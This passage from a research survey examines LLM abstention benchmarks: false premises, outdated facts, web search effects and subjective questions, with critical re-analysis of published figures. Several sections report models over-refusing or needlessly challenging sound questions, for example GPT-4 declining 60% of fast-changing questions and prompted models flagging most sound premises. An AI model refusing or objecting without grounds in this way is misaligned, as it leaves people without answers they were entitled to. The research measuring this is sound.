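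Some of the merged categories call for quite different replies. AbstentionBench counts unsupported requests, such as one to translate a recording, as unknown answers, but anyone who speaks Italian and has the recording could translate it. The model can't because it doesn't accept audio. A model that does should instead point out that the file is missing and ask for it, which would make this a case of underspecified context. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the related criticism that SelfAware, KUQ and AbstentionBench categorize each question the same way for every model.

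The classifications disagree most about counterfactuals. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped all 568 counterfactual questions because a model could speculate or answer creatively, so it is unclear that it should abstain. This seems right, since someone who asks what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence surely knows that nobody can be certain, and wants to hear some likely consequences. KUQ treats a confident answer to this question as the same kind of failure as a confident prediction of the best stock in ten years.

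The 2024 survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* merges categories further, putting both SelfAware and KUQ under knowledge that no human has. That description fits unsolved problems in physics but not the weight of the watermelon, which anyone with a scale could measure.

### Three questions that fit more than one category

KUQ labels the question "Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected?" a false assumption because Detroit wasn't chosen as the host, although the question has the form of a counterfactual. The matching category in CoCoNot would be false presumptions. SelfAware has no category for counterfactuals or false assumptions, so the nearest is imagination, which covers speculation about the future.

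KUQ labels the question a false assumption, so AbstentionBench includes it and the model should abstain. If two of the three workers had chosen "counterfactual" instead, Kirichenko and colleagues would have removed it.

The question also has an answer. Since Detroit was not elected, the "if" clause is true, and the next Games will be in Los Angeles in 2028. In 2023 the answer was Paris, so the question also goes out of date. The best reply says that Detroit wasn't chosen and then names Los Angeles. AbstentionBench's judge is instructed to accept a corrected premise followed by an answer, so this reply should count as an abstention. KUQ's scorer would probably miss it, as SelfAware's would.

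KUQ labels "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" ambiguous, and AbstentionBench therefore treats it as underspecified intent. But the asker fairly clearly wants a weight and just doesn't say which watermelon, so the question looks more like the one about the dog's medicine, a case of underspecified context. It would probably come under "too many variables" in SelfAware and under underspecified requests in CoCoNot.

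Part of the confusion comes from KUQ, which published the category as "ambiguous" but called it "underspecified" in its guide for workers. An ambiguous question has several possible meanings, while an underspecified one can have a single clear meaning and still lack a detail. The label makes little difference to the ideal reply, which would give a typical range and suggest weighing the fruit.

One CoCoNot prompt is a request for film recommendations "based on your understanding of my personal data". CoCoNot labels it humanizing, and AbstentionBench files it under subjective questions. SelfAware's closest category is "completely subjective". In KUQ it could count as controversial, since the answer depends on the person, or as a false assumption, since the model may have no personal data about the user.

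The false assumption is the more urgent problem, though taste also affects the answer. A model that treated this as an ordinary subjective question might suggest films for several tastes without mentioning that it knows nothing about the user. OLMo 7B did worse and made up a profile of the user as a movie lover who appreciates good drama. A better reply would say that the model has no data about the user and ask which films they have enjoyed. The request would be reasonable, though, for an assistant with access to the user's viewing history.

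A single label is thus a poor guide to what a good reply to these questions should contain. Giving a question several labels, or recording the acceptable replies next to the category, would help. KUQ comes closest to this because its workers explained in ordinary language what is wrong with the questions.

### What the wording can give away

Questions written to fit a category help researchers find which kinds a model handles badly, and the stored reasons let them check the model's explanation as well as its abstention. But people who write questions for a category with an example in front of them tend to copy the example's form. Amayuelas and colleagues note that counterfactuals are the easiest of their questions to recognize at first sight because they use phrases such as "what if". Questions about the future often contain "will" and a date. A model could learn to hedge whenever these words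 appear, whether or not the answer is known.

KUQ's answerable questions offer only limited protection against this, because different people wrote them for different purposes. The base models also started to improve after only about 256 training questions, and the chat models after about 512. That is very little material for learning what humanity doesn't know, but it might be enough to pick up a style of question or to bring out an ability that the models already had.

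Deng and colleagues control the wording better by pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable version of itself. For example, "What fruit can be found at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?" has an answer, but changing "fruit" to "animal" gives the question a false premise. A model can't separate the two by their opening words or length, so it needs some information about the trophy.

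They used this method mainly to make training data. For each of four categories (incomplete, futuristic, incorrect and ambiguous), they wrote five pairs by hand. A language model then followed these examples to rewrite 5,568 answerable questions. They chose these four categories because earlier classifications shared them, so subjective questions are left out. For testing, they wrote 320 new unanswerable questions by hand, 80 in each category.

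Some categories don't allow such a small change. For example, turning a question about the past into one about the future usually requires changing the tense or the date, which brings back the clue.

The automatic rewriting can also fail to make a question unanswerable. To filter the results, Deng and colleagues had the model score how much each new question and reply differed from the original pair, and kept those that scored above 80. They didn't ask it to check whether the questions were unanswerable, because a model that can't recognize such questions would judge them poorly. But a high score only shows that the question has changed. "What metal is the Wimbledon trophy made of?" has an answer and could still pass the filter, though they argue that a rewrite is unlikely to change a question this much.

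## False premises in real and invented questions

In linguistics, a presupposition is a statement that a question takes for granted, and a false premise is a presupposition that isn't true. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" has a false premise because it presupposes that a linguist invented it. "Did a linguist invent the lightbulb?" doesn't presuppose this, so it can be answered correctly with "no".

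*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of replying to questions with false premises. A reply can accept the premise, as Google did in January 2021 when it answered the title question with "Thomas Edison". It can be just "I don't know" or "This question is unanswerable". Or it can correct the premise: "No linguist invented the lightbulb. Thomas Edison, who usually gets the credit, was an inventor."

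The answer "Thomas Edison" is close to what the asker wanted, but it leaves them thinking that Edison was a linguist. "I don't know" adds no new error, but the asker may conclude that the linguist's name is lost. The correction removes the mistake and still names the person they were probably looking for.

Five raters compared different replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. They clearly preferred a reply that explained the problem to one that said only "This question is unanswerable". They also preferred it to a reply that gave a random sentence from a related Wikipedia article as the reason, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. Two of the researchers had already confirmed that the presuppositions failed, so the result applies to justified corrections, and not necessarily to every correction a model produces.

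### Invented questions: FalseQA

To build the FalseQA dataset, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, had 20 annotators write 2,365 questions with false premises, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" The annotators then changed each question as little as possible to make its premises true, and explained what was wrong with the original.

Hu and colleagues told the annotators to make the false premises obvious. They wanted to test whether models use knowledge they already have, and a model might miss an obscure falsehood because it lacked the relevant knowledge. For example, they asked GPT-3 and three other models of about the same size, "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" All four answered as if tigers laid eggs, even though they answered no when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs.

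Training can bring out this knowledge. MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, challenged only 9% of the false premises in a sample before training. After training on 1,187 pairs from FalseQA, it caught 89%, but it also wrongly flagged 13% of questions from ARC-DA, a set of ordinary school science questions. When Hu and colleagues added some ARC-DA questions to the training, the false alarms on ARC-DA dropped to 1.4%, and the model still caught 86% of the false premises.

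They call this promising, but the published precision and recall imply that the final model still flagged about 12% of FalseQA's own sound questions, down from 15% before the mixing. The extra training therefore seems mostly to have taught the model to recognize ARC-DA questions. It did much less to help the model tell true premises from false ones in similarly worded questions.

The paired questions are also less alike than the design intends. One annotator changed a question about where a tennis match was launched in the 1200s into one about where the French Open was held in 2021, so a model could tell the two apart by the date alone.

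### Real questions: CREPE and (QA)²

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) wanted *CREPE* to contain false premises that people actually believe, so they collected questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One person asked why saunas don't burn people badly if water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam.

Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment identified a false presupposition. A third annotator settled disagreements. Of the 8,466 labelled questions, 2,202 (26%) had a false presupposition, and the share was 25% in the test set.

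(QA)² (2023), which Najoung Kim and others built from search-engine queries, is much smaller. The three datasets compare as follows:

| | FalseQA | CREPE | (QA)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hired annotators | Reddit posts | Search queries |
| Size | 2,365 pairs | 8,466 labelled questions | 283 questions of each kind in the test set |
| Share with a false premise | 50%, by design | 26% | 50% in the test set |
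| Example | List a software that is developed by Edison. | How exactly is current stored in power plants? | Where was the Titanic built Southampton |

False premises are harder to detect in real questions than in invented ones. Two people who could search the web but not see the Reddit comment scored a macro-F1 of 70.9% on a sample of CREPE, averaging the F1 scores for questions with and without false presuppositions. Labeling every question as free of false presuppositions would score 42.9%. The best model without the comment scored 67.1%. In contrast, Hu and colleagues say that an average person can classify almost all of FalseQA correctly.

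The main reason is that the writer of a FalseQA question knows the premise is false and makes that easy to see, while the person on Reddit believed the premise. Catching the error in a Reddit question therefore takes knowledge that the asker didn't have, and often some understanding of physics or engineering.

But some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Yu and colleagues analysed 44 mistakes that people made without the comment. They attributed 19 to genuine disagreement, such as whether the asker was assuming the statement, and ten to conflicting information on the web. In another five the label was wrong, and only five came from failing to find the evidence.

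With the comment, people scored 85.1%, but this score partly measures whether they agree with the commenter. For example, one question in CREPE is "How can light bounce off objects but it has no mass." CREPE labels "light bounces off objects" as a false premise because the top comment says that atoms absorb the light first. Most people would call reflection bouncing, and a good answer could explain that light carries momentum without having mass, but under CREPE's label that answer would miss a false premise.

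Neither dataset shows how common false premises are in everyday use. FalseQA was designed so that 50% of its questions contain one, and CREPE's questions come from a forum where people ask about things that puzzle them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, checked 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13%. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%.

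They contrast the 13% with 21% from Kim and colleagues, but the 21% is an estimated share of the unanswerable questions in one dataset, not of all questions. It also includes questions whose premises are merely unsupported by a particular Wikipedia article, and some of those premises may be true.

### False premises inside routine tasks

Current models usually correct an obvious false premise when it is the only thing in the prompt. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 300 requests with false premises, then tested eight models on them. One request was for a summary of the speech Einstein gave on winning the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. The models corrected between 80% and 99% of these premises.

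Chen and colleagues then put the same requests inside ordinary tasks. For example, a student writing a thesis might ask for 50 words in a certain format "without any extra explanations". The models left out many of the corrections they had made before. Chen and colleagues call this suppression and report rates from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

These rates need care, because each premise got up to ten versions of the task and counted as suppressed if the model fully complied with any one of them. Suppose a model gives in to one version in five. If the versions were independent, it would give in at least once on 89% of the premises. A separate experiment, apparently with a single version per premise, gives a better idea of what one user would see:

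| Model | Suppressed in at least one of up to ten versions | Full compliance, request alone | Full compliance, request inside a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 1.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.2% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The effect is still large for four of these five models. But GPT-5.1, which looks worst in the first column, complied much less often than DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok with only one chance to fail.

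Much of the effect comes from instructions that discourage comments. With a 50-word limit alone, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the false premises. This rose to 61% when the user added that there was no need to verify the basics, and to 90% when the user asked for everything to be stated as fact without caveats. A student who asks for no disclaimers probably doesn't want a false statement in their thesis, even if the model is arguably just following instructions.

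With the tiger question, the models also failed to use a fact they had, but here they use the relevant fact until the user adds a task. A benchmark of questions without added tasks, such as FalseQA, would miss this problem. All 300 requests by Chen and colleagues contain false premises, so they can't be used to measure how often a model objects to a sound request.

The false premises are less clear-cut in one category, requests to compare AI models that did not exist, such as "GPT-6.5". Qwen3.5-9B complied with 68% of these requests, the highest rate among the categories tested on it. A model can't always distinguish an invented product from one released after its training data ended, and some of these names may eventually belong to real products.

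### An audit of a model on users' devices

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small language model that Apple offers to app developers. The model runs on the user's device, typically with no larger model or server to check its replies. The researchers gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and 150 answerable ones.

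The model answered 69.1% of the false-premise questions as if their premises were true, while rating its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. That threshold excluded hardly any answers, because the model's stated confidence was nearly always about 99. It refused only one of the 150 answerable questions (0.7%).

Three open models of similar size did better, with rates of 7% to 26%. Some of this gap may come from the confidence threshold, since accepting a false premise with a stated confidence of 70 doesn't count as a failure. The grader also relied on set phrases, so it can miss corrections. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of the operating system they used, so the result is hard to compare with later versions of the model.

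They also tried a disagreement filter like the one Kalai and colleagues tested, but with five answers to each question instead of two. On 76 of the false-premise questions, this cut confident answers from 75% to under 3%. However, the filter only abstains and doesn't correct the false premise, because disagreement between answers doesn't show which premise is false.

The filter also reduced the number of correct answers on ordinary trivia. Of 103 questions, the model originally answered 44 correctly. With the filter, it answered only 29, 24 of them correctly, so the app would lose 20 correct answers as well as 54 wrong ones.

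### Telling a model to challenge premises

A more direct remedy is to tell the model to look for false premises. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. Wagner fixed the hypotheses and design in advance. One prompt was a plain request for an answer, and the other added that if the question contained a false assumption, the model should "briefly point out what is wrong with it instead of answering".

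With the plain prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises, though this count also relied on set phrases and may be too low. With the added instruction, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. Some of these objections were false, such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic" (it is an antibiotic ointment).

Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. The instruction made it object more often but did not make it better at distinguishing false premises from sound questions.

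Something similar happened with FalseQA's much easier questions. Without worked examples, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 flagged 98.5% of the false premises, but its overall accuracy of 53.2% implies that it also flagged about 92% of the sound questions. Four pairs of worked examples reduced that share to about 39%.

Even when Llama was right to object, its correction was often wrong. An automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections accepted only 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises. The check probably rejected some good paraphrases, so the true rate may be higher.

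Wagner got better results by giving the challenge instruction only when a signal from inside the model suggested a bad question. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. He says this roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, but by the usual definition precision rose from 56% to 75% on this balanced sample. This is still an improvement, but the model now misses more than half of the false premises.

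Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared methods for handling false premises on CREPE, (QA)² and two other benchmarks, using several small open models and Gemini 3 Flash. In almost all settings, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions. Simply answering the question worked best on sound questions, and first asking the model whether the question had a false assumption tended to work worst.

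The models' weak point was fact-checking. Wang and colleagues gave the models individual presuppositions to judge, so the models didn't have to find them in a question. On Syn-QA², a set built by swapping names in simple facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false statements but also 24% of the true ones. Small models often rejected more than half of the true statements, even when given relevant passages.

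### The cost of each mistake

To compare methods, Wang and colleagues scored replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by how often they expect each kind of question:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T,$$

where V_F is the average score on false-premise questions and V_T the average on sound ones. One point lost on sound questions cancels 6.7 points gained on false premises. The scale only has room for a gain of four, so a method that loses more than 0.6 points on sound questions can't come out ahead. Plain answering had the best weighted score.

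This supports their warning about false alarms but doesn't measure answer quality in general. A reply to a sound question gets a 5 if it treats the question as normal and answers without needless doubt, and the criteria don't mention whether the answer is correct. A model that never challenged a premise could get full marks on sound questions while getting every fact wrong. The formula also gives equal weight to a point lost on either kind of question, which assumes that both losses are equally harmful, something the data can't establish.

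At the rates Wagner found for Llama, if 130 out of 1,000 questions have false premises, the challenge prompt would catch 96 of them and wrongly challenge 496 sound questions. That is about five false alarms for each false premise caught, so the prompt would be worth using only if accepting a falsehood did at least five times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio rises to about ten to one if only the corrections that passed the automatic check count. Using the internal signal to decide when to challenge lowers the ratio to about two to one, but that figure doesn't account for whether the corrections are right.

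A ratio of two to one might be acceptable. Hearing that Edison was a linguist will probably do no harm, but believing a false statement about a medicine might. A false correction about a medicine can be just as harmful, though, because someone who hears that Neosporin isn't an antibiotic is left with a false belief instead of a useful answer.

High stakes are therefore a weak reason to challenge more premises unless the model can check them. On Cancer-Myth, a set of questions based on common myths about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but also 67% of the true ones, and web search didn't help. Some of the rejected statements may have been about the patient's own situation, which no outside source could confirm. But patients who get that many unfounded objections may well start ignoring the valid ones.

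Wagner prompted the model to object instead of answering, so each false alarm left the user without an answer. When a premise seems doubtful, a model could instead point out the doubtful part and then answer on the assumption that the premise is true. If the premise is in fact true, the user has only read an unnecessary sentence.

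## Outdated facts: questions whose answers change

The question of who runs a company contains no false premise, and anyone can look up the answer. But a language model may get it wrong if the company has changed its chief executive since the model's knowledge cut-off. The training data contain the old name, perhaps thousands of times, and nothing in them shows that it is out of date.

### How FreshQA sorts and scores its questions

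Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, released FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose answers they promised to keep up to date. Researchers and freelancers wrote the questions to look like something a person might type into a search engine. The test set has 500 of them, originally 125 of each type:

| Type | How often the answer changes | Example, with the answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
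| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? (Corgis) |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? (Five) |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie? (*Babylon*) |
| False premise | Not applicable | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He didn't play) |

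The writers recorded the year each answer last changed and a web page that supports it. Vu and colleagues added a date for the next review and dropped questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. They expected some questions to change type. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become a fast-changing question if he married again.

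FreshQA has two scoring modes. Relaxed scoring depends only on whether the main answer is right, while Strict scoring gives no credit if anything in the reply is false or out of date. Both require a confident, definite answer, or one that the reader can plainly infer. "I don't know" therefore scores zero on a question with a sound premise, so the original FreshQA does not reward a model for abstaining when its information is old.

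Strict scoring can even penalize a useful warning that an answer may be out of date. One model replied that there were 193 member nations in the United Nations "as of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021". The number was still correct, but the reply failed because it didn't make clear whether the number still held. The same warning was acceptable in a reply about the first footballer to score 100 international goals, because that answer cannot change.

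This rule probably explains an odd result for GPT-4, which Vu and colleagues tested without web search in April 2023. Under Strict scoring, it answered 64.3% of the never-changing questions correctly, 12.0% of the fast-changing ones and only 4.0% of the slow-changing ones. Slow-changing facts should be easier than fast-changing ones, but GPT-4 may have attached a warning to many slow-changing answers that were still correct. Its overall score was 17.8 percentage points higher under Relaxed scoring.

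GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. FreshQA counts these refusals as failures, although many were probably the most sensible reply a model with old information could give.

### One cut-off date for all the models

Kirichenko and colleagues turned FreshQA into a test of abstention for AbstentionBench. Their rule is that a question is unanswerable if its answer has changed since the most recent knowledge cut-off among the models they tested. To apply it, they compared the versions of FreshQA dated 28 October and 18 December 2024, and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer differed between the two. (They also use the "temporal" prompts from CoCoNot, but describe no comparison of dates for these.)

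Using the latest cut-off means the unanswerable label holds for nearly every model. If an answer changed after the newest model's training data ended, the new answer isn't in the older models' training data either. Comparing models by abstention recall is therefore reasonably fair.

The answerable label is much less reliable. If a model's training data end in December 2023, they don't include answers that changed between then and late October 2024, but the rule still labels those questions answerable if the new answers stayed the same until 18 December. The model loses accuracy if it gives the old answer. If it warns that its information may be out of date, AbstentionBench's judge counts the warning as an abstention, which is an over-abstention because the question is labelled answerable. This affects fewer questions for a model with a later cut-off, so that model can have better accuracy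 and precision without being any better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

Even a model with the latest cut-off has no information about which answers changed during those 51 days. Two questions about current office holders may look exactly alike, but one is labelled unanswerable only because someone resigned in November. The sensible policy is to add a warning to every answer that could have changed, which would give perfect recall but poor precision because most answers probably stayed the same. Kirichenko and colleagues did see precision fall on outdated questions in models that had gone through the Tülu 3 training.

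Models can also reach high recall on these questions fairly easily. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, abstained on 95% of the outdated questions in AbstentionBench. It abstained on only 74% in a reduced version of the benchmark, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of questions.

On the FreshQA questions, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with better accuracy tended to abstain less often when they should have. A model that gives definite answers more readily will get more of the answerable questions right and abstain less on the unanswerable ones, so this result doesn't show that greater knowledge makes a model overconfident about old facts. The single cut-off could also contribute to the pattern, since an older model that often warns that its information may be outdated would have low accuracy and high recall. Calculating accuracy only on facts that had not changed since each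 model's own cut-off would remove the effect of the single cut-off, but not the effect of readiness to answer.

### One question, three systems

Suppose Ruiz is mayor of the invented town of Northbridge until Okafor replaces her on 1 March. On 1 June, someone asks three systems, "Who is the mayor of Northbridge?"

| System | Information available | Good reply | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cut-off in December, no search | Ruiz is mayor | It was Ruiz in December, but that may have changed | Unanswerable |
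| B: cut-off in April, no search | Okafor took over in March | Okafor | Answerable |
| C: cut-off in December, live web search | Ruiz in the training data, Okafor on the town's website | Okafor | Answerable |

If a benchmark labels this question unanswerable for everyone, B and C are marked wrong for giving the right name. If it labels the question answerable for everyone, A loses marks for giving an appropriate warning, and would score no higher if it named Ruiz.

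AbstentionBench's rule doesn't solve this. If researchers test only A, the latest cut-off is before the mayor changed, so the question counts as unanswerable and A's warning counts as a correct abstention. If they also test B, the latest cut-off moves to April, so the question counts as answerable for both models and A's warning counts as an over-abstention, although nothing about A, the question or the town has changed.

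In February, before the change, A and C could both have correctly named Ruiz. Whether a question counts as "outdated" therefore depends on when someone asks it and on the model's training data and tools. B can't rule out another change in May, so it could safely add "as of April" to its answer. C depends on its search results. If the search returns an article from last year, C may name Ruiz even more confidently than A.

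### When web search helps and when it harms

Search works well against outdated facts on FreshQA, though many errors remain. Vu and colleagues developed FreshPrompt, which puts Google results into the prompt in date order, along with worked examples of how to reason about them. FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's Strict score from 28.6% to 75.6%, and from 12.0% to 59.2% on fast-changing questions.

Search can also make a model worse at noticing false premises. With Self-Ask, a method that splits a question into smaller ones and looks each one up, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 51.1% on questions with sound premises but fell from 25.8% to 12.9% on those with false premises. FreshPrompt improved GPT-3.5 on both, to 62.5% and 36.3%, perhaps because its worked examples include some false premises. Adding an instruction to check the premise then raised accuracy on false premises to 59.7% but lowered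 it on sound ones to 27.1%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4's accuracy on sound premises by only 2.9 points.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by a team from Apple and Duke University, studied the effect on abstention more directly. The team assembled 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones of similar length and topic. Nine models answered them without search and with up to ten searches of an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia per question. The LLM that judged the replies agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100.

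On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention recall from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper describes these as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, which are relative changes. The gain is 13.3 percentage points and the loss is 7.0.

More than half of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose recall dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. Leaving out Hermes3-3B also changes which kinds of question search seems to harm:

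| Kind of question | Recall without → with search, all nine models | The same, without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Underspecified context | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |

For the other eight models, search did not lower scores on average when the answer was unknown, but it lowered them by about four points on each of the other kinds of question. One example shows how search can make a response worse. Without search, Llama-3.2-3B responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by asking which shooting the user meant. After one search, it described a shooting at a concert in Ohio in 2004. The search had found an event that fitted the question, and the model answered as if the user had meant that event.

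When the team raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its recall fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. This may be partly because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. Of the documents that five of the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% indicated that the question had no answer.

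Telling six of the models that the question might be unanswerable raised their average recall with search from 50.2% to 60.2%, compared with about 52% without search or the extra instruction. It also lowered their accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Search therefore doesn't have to make a model less likely to abstain, though this prompt might also have raised recall without search.

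None of these results covers outdated questions, which the team left out on the assumption that search supplies current facts. When they replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, the six models' accuracy dropped by only 0.3 points. The drop was probably small because few of the answers had changed in those seven years, so it doesn't show that old sources are harmless. Running the same comparison on FreshQA's fast-changing questions would be a much better test.

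### Keeping the labels valid

A benchmark can label the Northbridge question correctly for each system if it records the date the answer last changed before the test and the date of the model's knowledge cut-off. Without search, the question is answerable if the change came before the cut-off and unanswerable if it came after. With live search, it is answerable in either case, provided the search can reach a current source.

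This requires dated answers in the dataset, and a record of the cut-off, the tool setting and the test date for every run. FreshQA gives only the year in which an answer last changed, which is too coarse for a model whose training data end mid-year. But FreshQA has dated versions, so at least for models trained since it began, researchers could compare the version closest to each model's cut-off with the one closest to the test date, rather than use the same two versions for every model.

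Cut-offs are less sharp than this rule suggests. Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT knew about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, although its official cut-off was September 2021. Events from the last weeks before a cut-off probably appear in few training documents. It would be safer to leave out questions whose answers changed within a few months before or after the cut-off.

The prompt matters as well. In the FreshQA tests, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had access to the current date, and the other models did not. Without the current date, a model has no way to determine whether its information is a week or three years old. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues told models in the prompt that their knowledge was last updated in December 2023, which may not be correct for every model.

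Other kinds of labels can expire too. While building the test set for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, the team removed a FalseQA question about when a television character died. The character was alive when the annotators wrote the question, so the premise was false, but a later episode could make it true. The team kept "Where was the last world cup held?", with "Qatar" as the answer. That was correct when the paper came out in March 2026, but not after that summer's tournament in North America, so a model that searches the web and answers correctly would now be marked wrong.

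## Subjective questions and unclear intent: when "I don't know" is a poor reply

If someone asks a model whether it would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea, "I don't know" isn't much use to them. The model could instead describe what draws people to each, name a favourite, or ask what kind of trip the person would enjoy. A benchmark that labels this question unanswerable needs a rule for which of these replies count as abstentions. That rule depends on what makes a good reply, which can't be looked up the way a chief executive's name can.

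### What the source datasets were built for

AbstentionBench includes moral dilemmas from a dataset called MoralChoice and place-dependent questions from SituatedQA. Their makers had other purposes in mind.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a survey of 28 language models. Each of its 1,367 scenarios offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, the choice is meant to be hard, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

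Some models declined to answer a few scenarios in the survey, so Scherrer and colleagues told the models not to say they couldn't answer moral questions. They gave each model every high-ambiguity scenario in six wordings, ten times per wording, and measured how evenly its choices were split. They dropped invalid replies, and if a model gave no valid reply to a wording, they recorded an even split.

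Uncertainty in this survey is therefore different from abstention. A model that confidently picks each action half the time would look uncertain but have an abstention recall of zero.

An abstention test built from the survey would most naturally label the high-ambiguity scenarios unanswerable, so it would rely on the labels that were checked less rigorously. Three annotators judged each low-ambiguity scenario, and Scherrer and colleagues removed any that the majority found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity set, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used a language model to generate many more, and removed duplicates and incoherent ones themselves. They don't report having anyone else check that people found these choices hard.

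*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) claims that even the high-ambiguity scenarios have one action closer to common sense. In its example, a driver who has hit a deer can leave it badly injured or kill it to end its pain. Many people would call for help instead, but the survey doesn't offer that option. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) still uses MoralChoice as a forced-choice test to measure how often two models pick the same action.

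*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) tests whether a system gives the right answer for a particular time or place. Existing datasets had few place-dependent questions because annotators had often rejected them as ambiguous, so Zhang and Choi took search queries that named a place and used software to delete the name. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria.

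Three annotators judged whether the answer to each shortened question depended on the place, and at least two had to agree. They disagreed on a question about when electric trains were introduced, because the asker could mean the first in the world or the first in their own country. Zhang and Choi then supplied a place and checked whether the system's answer exactly matched the right one, so a system that asked "Which country?" would have scored zero.

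An abstention test leaves out the place, and the model should detect that the answer depends on it. This label is easier to defend than the one for moral dilemmas, because anyone can check that the two dates differ. But the people who typed the original queries named a place, so the shortened versions may not resemble the vague questions people really ask.

*CLAMBER* (2024), which isn't among AbstentionBench's 20 datasets, addresses unclear intent more directly. Its roughly 12,000 items cover many kinds of ambiguity and test whether a model can both identify an ambiguous request and clarify it. Testing both is sensible because a model can notice an ambiguity and still ask a useless question about it. The models of the time had trouble with these tasks.

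### Should a qualified answer count?

Suppose a model replies to the space-or-sea question, "It's a matter of taste, but I'd choose space for the view." The result depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| AbstentionBench's definition, which includes replies with caveats | Probably a correct abstention |
| A strict rule that the reply must not pick an option | Missed abstention |
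| SelfAware's similarity scorer | Probably a missed abstention |
| A rule that the reply must say "I don't know" | Missed abstention |
| A forced-choice survey like MoralChoice | A vote for space |

A benchmark score can depend heavily on whether qualified preferences count as abstentions. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 20 of 100 subjective questions, gives a qualified preference on 50 and picks an option without a caveat on 30. Its abstention recall is 70% if qualified preferences count and 20% if they don't.

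These replies should arguably count, because they acknowledge that the question has no single right answer, which is what the label means, and then give the person something to think about. A strict rule would also mark "1959 in the United States, 1996 in Nigeria" wrong, though it is surely a better reply than "I don't know".

The argument for demanding abstention is that a model could put "it's a matter of taste" in front of every answer and still leave the reader with a recommendation. This matters more if different models recommend the same thing. In the MoralChoice survey, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 often had clear preferences on the high-ambiguity scenarios, and these preferences were strongly correlated (at least 0.75 for every pair). For instance, all four strongly favoured refusing the mother's request. However, the prompts discouraged them from declining to answer,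 so the survey doesn't show how often they would volunteer such a view.

That is a good reason for caution with moral dilemmas, but a weak one for holidays. A better rule for both would be to fail any reply that presents a matter of judgement as settled. "I'd choose space" would pass and "Space is the better choice" would fail, though an LLM judge might struggle with replies in between. For place-dependent questions, a reply could pass if it makes clear which place each answer applies to.

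### Scoring the explanation

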